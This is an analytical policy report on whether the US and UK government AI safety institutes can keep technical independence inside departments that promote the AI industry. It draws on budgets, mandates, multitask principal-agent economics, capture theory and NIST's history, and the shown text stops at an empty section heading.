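# Can government AI safety institutes stay technically independent inside departments that promote the AI industry?

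## What government AI safety institutes do and who they answer to

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models for serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed. Official names vary and have changed. The American body (the "US centre" in this report) has had three names, and the British body (the "UK institute") has had two.

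The US centre is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both departments also have the job of helping industry grow, which gives them a dual mandate to promote an industry and check its safety. The usual fear about dual mandates is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it should be checking. An institute in this position needs technical independence, meaning the freedom to choose what to test, how to test it, what to conclude and what to publish. This does not require legal separation from the parent department, and an institute can lose it even if the law stays the same.

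### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test whether a new model would help an amateur break into a company's network, for example, testers build a practice network, give the model the software tools a human intruder would use, and tell it to fetch a file from a protected machine. They run the task many times, because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and record how far it gets on each run. They then repeat the task with the model's safeguards switched off, to learn what it could do for someone who got round them. To measure "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person, they can compare two groups of novices on the same task, one with the model and one without.

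A good deal of judgement goes into this. Someone decides how many attempts the model gets, how much computing time, and whether a run counts if the model reached the file through a flaw in the test setup. A stingy choice can make a dangerous model look harmless. Methods are also still moving. The draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the US centre. "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current word for AI.)

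Usually no law obliges a company to give an institute access to its models, so institutes rely on voluntary agreements to test them, often before release. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that companies agree partly because refusing a government body risks stronger enforcement later. It adds that institutes may see sensitive information from other agencies that private testers cannot get, which makes the tests more useful to companies. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also offers to help developers make their models safer and more secure.

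In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed early to give access, which has stayed voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for federal oversight that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as "voluntary", in quotation marks. Under this arrangement, an institute has to stay on good terms with the companies as well as with its minister.

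### From a British taskforce to a family of institutes

Government AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Its purpose, according to the announcement's title, was to help the UK "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI, so promotion was part of the project from the start. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the international summit at Bletchley Park. The US institute was set up the same month, with $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan created its own in February 2024, and the European Union opened its AI Office early that year. By October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies, including Singapore, France and Canada.

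Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical bodies inside government that worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They argue that these traits helped, because a small expert body could recruit well-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano in the US and Geoffrey Irving in the UK, and its lack of regulatory power kept it out of some political fights. Araujo and colleagues also thought the risk of capture might be lower inside government than in a body run by industry. But they noted that analysts worried that closeness to the companies, however productive, could affect the institutes' impartiality.

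That comparison is with industry-led bodies, so it leaves open how an institute fares when the government itself wants the industry to win, a question that became more pressing between 2024 and 2025. Of the three traits, the narrow safety remit has held up worst.

### New names and new duties

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's research in 2026 is broader than the new name suggests, which implies a narrower focus on crime and national security. It covers cyber misuse, alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), the control of systems that do not, and the use of AI to influence what people believe.

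The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick declared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. This was an odd complaint to bring against an institute that had no power to impose a standard on anybody. The statement made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and gave it six duties:

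1. write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
3. assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
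4. look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
5. coordinate testing with the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and others;
6. represent American interests abroad, "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and ensure US dominance of international standards.

Much of the first two duties carries over from the earlier institute, which already wrote guidelines and had agreements with developers, but the older framing faded. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* recalls that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had described a body concerned with reducing the risks of models and with watermarking, which marks synthetic content so people can recognise it. The institute's international work had meant talking to allies about common ground. The sixth duty is new and, unlike the rest, is advocacy.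 If the centre's staff find a serious flaw in an American model, they give an argument to the foreign regulators whom the centre has to argue against.

The centre got its third name after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports. By mid-October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties in almost the same words, with "SI" for "AI" and fewer mentions of one particular NIST laboratory. The 2026 renaming therefore made no substantive change to the mandate, unlike the change in 2025.

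### The parents and what they are for

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) quotes NIST's mission as "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology. The International Trade Administration, also in the Commerce Department, has a more plainly promotional purpose. It works to strengthen American industry against foreign competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

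Britain's October 2026 budget package combined support for the AI industry with funding for safety in one announcement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to "scale up home grown AI firms" and to keep the country safe from threats. The safety money included an additional £120 million for the UK institute, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to about $161 million.

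The UK institute has £66 million a year before the new money, about eight times the US centre's budget at the same exchange rate. The US centre has $11.0 million for fiscal 2026, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. The administration has asked Congress to raise that to $28.0 million for 2027. The House committee's briefing gives the total as $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $0.9 million of general adjustments.

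The American and British figures in the table below are for 2026. The figures for the other four bodies come from Araujo and colleagues and date from 2024 or earlier.

| Body | Parent and its economic aim | Budget | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department: innovation and industrial competitiveness | $11.0m in fiscal 2026; $28.0m requested for 2027 | Tests by voluntary agreement; cannot regulate |
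| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in a government that aims to scale up British AI firms | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Tests by voluntary agreement; cannot regulate |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | €46.5m to set up | Regulates AI across the EU market |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Unclear | Surveys, test methods and standards; cannot regulate |
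| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Federal government, which presented the money as "securing Canada's AI advantage" | C$50m | Evaluations |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority, which gave the centre its safety role | $37m to set up, in 2022 | Research |

Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office can enforce a law. The Japanese institute most resembles the American and British ones, but it announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations.

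An institute's host department is only part of who it answers to. The US centre has no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously passed a bill in June 2026 to give it one, under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage it jointly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move.

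The UK institute can also reach the Prime Minister without going through its department. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Such direct access can shield technical staff from a department that promotes the AI industry, but it can also bring them closer to politics.

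### Five controls

An institute's technical independence depends on who controls five things: its agenda, methods, publications, appointments and staff, and money. A parent department may control some of these tightly and ignore the others, so the word "independent" is too coarse for comparing institutes.

An institute's agenda is its choice of what to test. In the US, the Commerce Secretary outlined it in the six duties, two of which concern adversaries' systems, and the centre's work has followed that outline. NIST lists assessments of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, among the centre's work since mid-2025. Those assessments may be sound, but a slanted agenda is hard to detect because every test an institute runs can be sound even if it never runs the inconvenient ones.

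Method covers the choices in the network example: attempts, tools, computing time and what counts as success. It also covers statistical analysis, and NIST has argued that evaluators should disclose which statistical model they use. Ministers have little reason to interfere with these choices and seldom have the skill to do so. Outsiders can also check method more easily than anything else an institute does if the institute shares its tools, as the UK institute did when it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

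Publication involves deciding who sees a result, in how much detail and how soon. The company that supplied the model may have a say in these decisions alongside the department. An institute can publish plenty of guidance on method while withholding its findings about named models, so counting its documents reveals rather little about how open it is.

Whoever controls staffing chooses the director, can remove or reassign senior people, and sets how many experts the institute may hire. The House bill on the US centre caps the number of "critical technical experts". Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed lifting the cap but withdrew the amendment, saying the right number was not yet clear. Both the companies and the minister can gain influence over an institute through recruitment. The UK institute's more than 100 technical staff include people from leading AI firms, and Leung used to lead a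 team at OpenAI.

The amount, duration and stated purposes of an institute's funding can all affect its independence. The American budget request for 2027 ties the centre's increase to "global adoption of American AI" and to market dominance over foreign competitors. About $5 million of it would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models while "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the British package with £120 million for the UK institute also included £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund. This link between testing and promotion is weaker, because the institute and the fund share a budget but the institute's grant doesn't include the fund's aims.

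## The case that a department promoting AI cannot house an independent evaluator

Critics of the institutes argue that a body cannot reliably judge an industry while it depends on people who want that industry to succeed. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, responded that AI systems meant for defence use need independent evaluation that "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf feared that officials would review such systems only briefly, in the name of security, and give them a "clean chit" before they were ready. The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation that takes no corporate donations.

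Khlaaf's statement concerns companies and the military and does not mention the parent department's job of growing the AI industry. But if partnerships with AI companies compromise an evaluator, a parent department whose success depends on those companies might do so too. The standard in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), that auditors be free from "commercial or political influence", covers both cases. The paper also includes government entities among the possible auditors, so it does not rule out state evaluation.

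Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI, including the UK institute, against criteria from political theory. Rost rated the institute "strained" on legitimacy, because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Rost also rated it "strained" on resilience, partly because politicians rather than technical staff had changed its scope. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost rated the institute higher on accountability because it publishes its evaluations and shares its testing software.

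An institute's weak position makes interference possible, but critics also need to explain how a department's desire for industry growth would affect test results. They can point to several ways this could happen, some of which require no bad faith.

### Countable work crowds out the rest

An agency with two conflicting jobs will tend to do the measurable one well and neglect the other, as Biber argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), a study of American federal agencies. This happens when effort on one job makes the other harder and the agency's overseers can measure one much better than the other. The overseers then reward the job they can measure, and the agency puts its effort there.

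A department promoting AI fits this description fairly well. It can count the investment that companies pledge and the data centres they build, but it cannot easily count the harm that safety work prevents. An institute can count the models it has tested, but that number is a poor measure of whether its tests would catch a dangerous one.

In Biber's theory, the distortion can arise even when an agency's staff want exactly what their overseers want, as long as the overseers are unsure of this and so have to rely on measurements. It does not require corruption, laziness or industry influence, so hiring honest people who care about safety is not enough to prevent it.

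The main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber, protect wildlife and provide for recreation. Congress pressed for higher timber sales when it set the budget, and the Service was slow to gather information about how well it was protecting wildlife. As timber became more valuable, the Service increasingly reopened areas it had closed to loggers. Congress responded in part with the Wilderness Act of 1964, which took away the agency's power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

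This example is awkward for critics of the AI institutes, because Biber concedes that parts of Congress may have been content with an agency that favoured timber. If ministers likewise prefer growth to caution, an institute that does little for safety gives them what they want. The theory would still explain the weak oversight, but it would give nobody in government a reason to fix it.

### The arithmetic of two tasks

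Biber's theory builds on *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), which studies an employer who wants several things from one worker. In one example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill the basic skills that the tests cover and spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing.

A simple case of their model shows the mechanism. Suppose one official works on both promotion and safety. Let e₁ be the official's effort on promotion and e₂ the effort on safety. The employer rewards each unit of effort at the rates b₁ and b₂. In a private firm the reward would be money, but in a ministry it is more likely to be praise, a better post or a larger team. The effort costs the official

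C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work on a task is more tiring than the last. γ (gamma) measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other. If γ is zero, a day spent on promotion does not make safety work harder. The closer γ is to 1, the more the two tasks draw on the same limited attention.

The official will keep adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. For promotion this point comes where e₁ + γe₂ = b₁, and for safety where e₂ + γe₁ = b₂. Solving the two equations together gives

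e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂) / (1 − γ²)

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²)

The reward for promotion, b₁, appears in the formula for safety effort with a minus sign. The table shows results for some illustrative values.

| Overlap between tasks (γ) | Reward for promotion (b₁) | Reward for safety (b₂) | Promotion effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
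| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

If the reward for promoting AI rises from 1 to 1.5 while the reward for safety stays the same, safety effort halves. If the reward for promoting AI reaches 2, safety work stops. Throughout, a minister could truthfully say that the department values safety as much as it did before.

The employer can raise the reward for safety as well, as in the fourth row, only if it can tell good safety work from bad. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who cannot measure one task at all can encourage it only by weakening the reward for the other. In one of their examples, a homeowner cannot measure how much care a builder takes. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, because a bonus would encourage speed at the expense of care. The equivalent for a growth ministry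 would be to stop rewarding its staff for growth, which is hard to imagine.

Their model also explains why the reward for safety is likely to be low to begin with. A worker whose pay depends on an unreliable measure runs the risk of losing out through bad luck, and the employer has to compensate for that risk. With the cost function above and no overlap between the tasks, the best reward for a task is

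b = B / (1 + rσ²)

Here B is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose a department values both tasks equally, so that B is 1 for each, and r is 1. If the variance is 0.25 for promotion and 3 for safety, the best rewards are 0.8 for promotion and 0.25 for safety. The department would reward safety at less than a third of the rate for promotion, even though it values both equally.

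All of this depends on γ being positive. If safety work made promotion easier, γ would be negative, and a higher reward for promotion would increase safety effort too. A positive γ seems a natural assumption for one official's working hours, but it is much less certain for a whole department, because trustworthy tests might help to sell a country's AI.

### Budgets, appointments and softened drafts

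According to Biber, governments have cruder tools for rewarding and punishing agencies than a firm has when it sets a sales commission. Congress can summon agency heads to unpleasant hearings, change an agency's budget or redraw its jurisdiction. The President can block an agency's plans and remove political appointees. Civil service rules protect ordinary staff from much of this, so the pressure probably falls mainly on the director and the total budget.

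A department that controls an institute's appointments and budget can influence its work without ever disputing a finding. Suppose a minister has two qualified candidates for director and picks the one who thinks fears about AI are overblown. The new director may hold that opinion honestly and run every test properly, but the institute will still look harder for some dangers than for others. Similarly, if the institute's budget grows after reassuring reports and stays flat after alarming ones, its managers will notice, even if nobody meant to influence them.

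Staff may also soften a report before anyone asks them to, which is known as anticipatory self-censorship. For example, an evaluator might find that a new model gives novices a fair amount of help with a dangerous biology task, and the data would support calling it either "substantial" help or "some" help. The minister is due to open a data centre with the model's developer next week. The evaluator expects senior officials to query "substantial" and the query to take a month, so the evaluator writes "some" without anyone having interfered.

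If staff do censor themselves in this way, a department's record of never blocking a report is only weak evidence that its institute is independent, because the institute may just be cautious. But readers should also be wary of this argument, because a critic who treats every veto as proof of interference and every missing veto as proof of self-censorship has made the claim impossible to disprove.

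The evidence for this mechanism is much thinner than the theory behind the two-task model. Biber's account of the Forest Service is a partial parallel, in which employees' professional training and their beliefs about what colleagues thought helped keep the agency from collecting information on goals other than timber. But those employees failed to start work rather than toning down findings. A better test would compare institutes' drafts with the published versions, or their wording with that of outside testers who examined the same model. A consistent difference in one direction would be worth taking seriously.

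### Companies that can close the door

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent testing of AI depends on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". They write mainly about private evaluators, whom the companies invite in and often pay. Developers have reportedly given such evaluators limited details about their models and very little time to test them.

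Publicly funded government institutes avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on fees from the firms they evaluate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines "evaluator capture" as the risk created when an evaluator relies on the firms it evaluates for revenue. It compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated.

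An institute can still lose access to companies' models. Rost points out that companies can stop cooperating with the UK institute at any time. If one declines to hand over a model before release, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. An institute with a damaging result therefore has to weigh reporting it frankly against keeping the chance to test the company's next model, which may be more dangerous. Holding back can look like the responsible choice each time, so the reports become milder.

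The institutes' early record fits this worry but does not confirm it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that when the UK institute assessed four leading models in 2024, it published anonymised findings. Readers learned about the state of the technology but could not tell which company had the weaker safeguards. Security concerns or a new body's caution could also explain the anonymity. The same paper found that government and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with safety measures already in place, possibly because they had limited access to earlier versions.

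Companies have some reason to grant access, because publicly refusing to let a government body test a model would look bad and could strengthen the case for making such tests compulsory. An institute would also depend on voluntary access in any other department. That dependence is an argument for a legal right to test models, and it counts against the current parent departments only to the extent that they make the problem worse. They might do so by giving an unhappy company a second way to complain, through ministers who are hoping for its investment.

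Institutes can also create a conflict of interest by helping the companies they evaluate. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that one organisation should not provide services to a model's developers and later audit them. The UK institute offers to help companies strengthen their models' safeguards, and it also tests those safeguards. If a safeguard fails after the institute advised on it, staff have to report a failure that is partly their own. The help does make models safer, though, so ending it to avoid the conflict would sacrifice some safety.

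### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Officials who learn a subject from the companies' own experts can easily come to see its problems as those experts do.

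*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and resources are concentrated in a few hands. AI has all three features. Even excellent testers at an institute may still need the company to explain how it trained a model or what changed last week.

AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* tried to map such influence through press coverage. Its researchers drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This is decent evidence that companies worked hard to shape AI policy. But the researchers chose events where lobbying was to be expected, and influence over a law or a summit does not show that anyone changed a test result.

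Stigler's theory also fits the institutes imperfectly, because he was writing about regulators, who can protect established firms from competition. Most institutes have no such power, but they can offer reassurance, which may benefit the industry even if every finding is accurate. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that voluntary cooperation through the institutes could reduce the appetite for effective regulation, because governments can say somebody is already checking. They suggest that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies. That would protect the quality of the testing, but it would not stop a government from citing the testing as a reason to pass no laws.

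Interests other than the AI industry's could also capture an institute. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological" capture, which in an institute would mean bending evaluations to suit a political programme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. It raises this as a problem for a central AI regulator, but it also matters for where an institute is housed. Moving an institute from a growth department to a health or education department could replace a bias in favour of AI with a bias against it.

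### What changes if the institute is a separate unit

The two-task model assumes that the same people do both jobs, but an institute can have its own staff, who never have to attract an investor. In the model, the cost of effort for an official who works only on safety falls to ½e₂², so the official chooses e₂ = b₂. With a safety reward of 1, safety effort is 1, however much the department pays other people for promotion.

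Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion. They find that when an employer can divide many small tasks between two workers, it should give the hard-to-measure tasks to one and the easy-to-measure tasks to the other. It can then reward the second worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. The model that explains the danger of a dual mandate therefore supports a separate team as the remedy, but it does not require a separate department. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that real tasks often cannot be divided so neatly.

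The reply works better for Britain than for the United States. The UK institute's researchers test models and study safety, while other people find customers for British AI firms. The US centre's six duties include resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so the conflict exists inside the centre as well as in the department above it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure how well a worker does the main job, the more side activities the employer should forbid. On this reasoning, the centre should lose its advocacy duty even if it stays in the department.

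Having separate staff does much less to protect the institute's budget and appointments. A minister or senior official above the institute still divides money and political attention between safety and growth, and the two-task model applies to them as well. Here e₂ might be the effort they put into defending the institute's budget or backing an unwelcome finding. If the rewards for growth increase, that effort falls, so growth still crowds out safety even when the institute's own staff have no part in promoting the industry.

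Putting evaluators in a separate team also does not solve the problem of publication clearance if the department must still approve their reports. Self-censorship is likely to last as long as clearance does, though it should weaken if the director can publish without permission and staff do not depend on the parent department for their next job. None of these arrangements changes the companies' power to withhold access. Capture weakens a little because a separate team has fewer promotional ties to the companies, but its members still meet the companies' engineers constantly and rely on what they learn from them.

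A complete split would go further, and Congress has tried it several times. It divided the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and in 2002 it broke up the immigration service, which had both helped immigrants and enforced the law against them. But Biber expects splitting to have a limited role, because many goals are too entangled to separate. Having separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would be "just plain silly", since someone would have to coordinate them and would then face all the same conflicts.

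AI testing looks easier to separate than that, because a growth ministry and a security ministry can both use the same test result, whereas two agencies cannot put the same hillside to incompatible uses. Ministers would still choose between growth and caution, and the evaluator would only tell them what a model can do.

Biber also describes two ways for one agency to check another. It can comment on the other's decisions and rely on persuasion, or it can have the power to block them. An institute without regulatory powers can only comment, so its influence depends on who gets to read its findings. A parent department that controls publication can restrict who reads them without interfering with the tests.

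## The case that a department promoting AI is a workable home

The two-task model predicts harm to safety work only if promotion and safety compete. Ministers who have kept institutes in growth departments deny that they do. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, made the British case in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, ten days after renaming the UK institute. Kyle was optimistic about AI but argued that Britain would "not be able to seize the opportunity" unless it reduced the risks, which in the model means that γ is negative.

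Lutnick's 2025 statement on the US centre reflects a similar belief. He said the Commerce Department would use its "vast scientific and industrial expertise" to find weaknesses in American and foreign systems, and the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping it secure. Support also came from outside government and industry. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a sign that officials understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

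Several separate arguments support this position, and some are much better than others.

### Trusted tests help to sell AI

One argument is that a growth ministry has a commercial reason to want honest testing, because buyers will stop relying on tests that turn out to be wrong. A hospital whose managers cannot judge whether an AI system is safe might buy it if it passed a government test they trusted. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), from techUK, the trade body for British technology firms, similarly calls work on security concerns essential for public confidence and widespread adoption.

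NIST's testing of face recognition is a good precedent. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and a large 2019 study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers found that most performed differently across demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* still calls the testing programme the most respected in the world and treats the results as a benchmark for improvement. The association also pointed out that important government programmes used the most accurate algorithms. The firms with the best results had something to gain from an honest test, even one that made the industry as a whole look bad.

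A better face recognition algorithm gets a better score, but a more capable frontier AI model often gets a more alarming one, because the skills that make it useful also help an attacker. Tests of safeguards are closer to face recognition tests, since a developer can reasonably boast that its safeguards held.

Buyers also care about some risks more than others. The hospital will want to know whether the system leaks patients' records or treats some groups of patients worse, but it has less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. In his letter, Kyle points the UK institute towards this second kind of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Other parts of the department took over the work on bias. The argument from buyers' trust therefore applies best to work that Kyle had just removed from the institute's remit.

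Kyle could reply that a catastrophe would turn the public against AI whoever the victims were, and I think most ministers responsible for economic growth would agree. That belief gives them a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to publish a warning about one.

The difference matters most just before a release. The US centre might, for example, test a leading American company's next model and find, ten days before launch, that it would help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. Publishing the finding would probably strengthen trust in American testing over the next decade. But it would immediately hurt one company and the officials who had praised it, while the benefit would be spread across the industry and might arrive under another government. If the centre kept quiet, few buyers would ever know about the finding.

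A private warning may be enough when the company can fix the problem before launch. If the company disputes the finding or launches anyway, the minister has to choose between protecting the industry's long-term reputation and supporting the new product. The argument from trust shows that the goals of growth and honest testing align in the long run, but an institute needs protection when they conflict in the short run.

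### Companies share more with a body that cannot punish them

A developer that gives an unreleased model to a regulator may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers will want to share as little as possible. The US centre cannot fine the company or block the launch, and its testers may find a flaw in time for the company to fix it. Defenders of the present arrangement can therefore argue that an institute learns more without enforcement powers than it would with them.

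Government evaluators now have better access to models than they generally had in the institutes' early years. The US centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

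The argument is mainly about the centre's lack of power, though, and an institute could lack power in any department. A growth department may add some goodwill, because companies already deal with it as an ally. It is hard to tell how much this goodwill contributed, because models also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026 and companies had more reason to be seen cooperating.

Goodwill may also come with conditions. The centre renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain in its announcement what changed, but the renegotiation shows that new political priorities can reopen the terms of access.

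A more serious difficulty is that a company can fear a damaging report as much as a fine, so it may prefer an institute that does not publish its findings. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The company may value rigorous testing, or it may find the centre comfortable to deal with.

### A neutral laboratory in the Commerce Department

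NIST, founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, had a long tradition of neutral measurement before it tested any AI. Its usefulness to industry depends on rival companies accepting the same measurements, which they would soon stop doing if it favoured one of them. Chris Fall, the US centre's director in May 2026, appealed to this tradition when announcing the new agreements, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

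The tradition faced a severe test in 1953 over AD-X2, a battery additive sold by a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie. He said it could revive failing car batteries. It consisted mainly of Epsom salts and Glauber's salts. The bureau had been condemning such additives since 1925, and its repeated tests of AD-X2 found no benefit. Based on those tests, the Post Office issued a fraud order in February 1953 that stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

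The historian of science Martin (2025) recounts that the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks got the Post Office to suspend the order, and in March the department asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place", meaning that satisfied customers kept buying AD-X2.

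Scientists protested, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*. The committee that Congress had set up to oversee the bureau demanded Astin's reinstatement. Weeks let Astin stay on temporarily in April and confirmed him in the job in August. In October the National Academy of Sciences upheld the bureau's tests and its conduct.

This history gives considerable support to those who defend housing an institute in a commerce department. Astin remained director until 1969, and Martin argues that the scientists' victory helped win federal research institutions seven decades of considerable autonomy. Some people had urged the government to move the bureau out of the Commerce Department. *The Kelly Committee Report*, a summary published in *Physics Today* in December 1953, records that a review committee chaired by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone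 Laboratories rejected the idea, finding "no place better suited" to the bureau.

But the department had tried to remove Astin, and only a national campaign stopped it. The scientists also lost the dispute over the product. The Post Office dropped the fraud order, partly because a Senate committee considered AD-X2's effectiveness an open question, and Ritchie was free to go on selling it. The Kelly committee recommended dividing responsibility for policy on commercial product tests between the Commerce Secretary and the director. This gave a politician a recognised role in the kind of testing that had caused the trouble.

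Most of the bureau's work had never carried this risk. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the bureau tested a company's product only when another government agency asked, and usually kept brand names out of its publications. When it broke with these practices, it could get into trouble even if its measurements were right. In the 1940s the bureau's director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter correcting magazine articles that had overpraised a waterproofing paint called Aquella, and the bureau sent copies to more than 20,000 people. The governor of Georgia took up the complaints of would-be distributors, and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter, although nobody had challenged the technical results. The history identifies publication as the common element in the Aquella and AD-X2 affairs.

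An AI safety institute cannot easily protect itself by leaving company names out of its reports, because so few companies make frontier models that readers can often guess which one a report describes. The 2019 face recognition study, by contrast, reported unfavorable results about many developers. NIST's tradition is good evidence that a commercial department can house honest measurement, but weaker evidence that the department will tolerate a public verdict on an important company's main product.

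Government security agencies give the institutes some protection that does not depend on tradition. The UK institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, experts from several agencies may take part in the centre's evaluations and regularly comment on its work. These agencies need to know what a model can actually do, so their involvement makes results harder to distort. But they can read the results in secret, so they have little need for them to be made public.

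### Surviving a change of government

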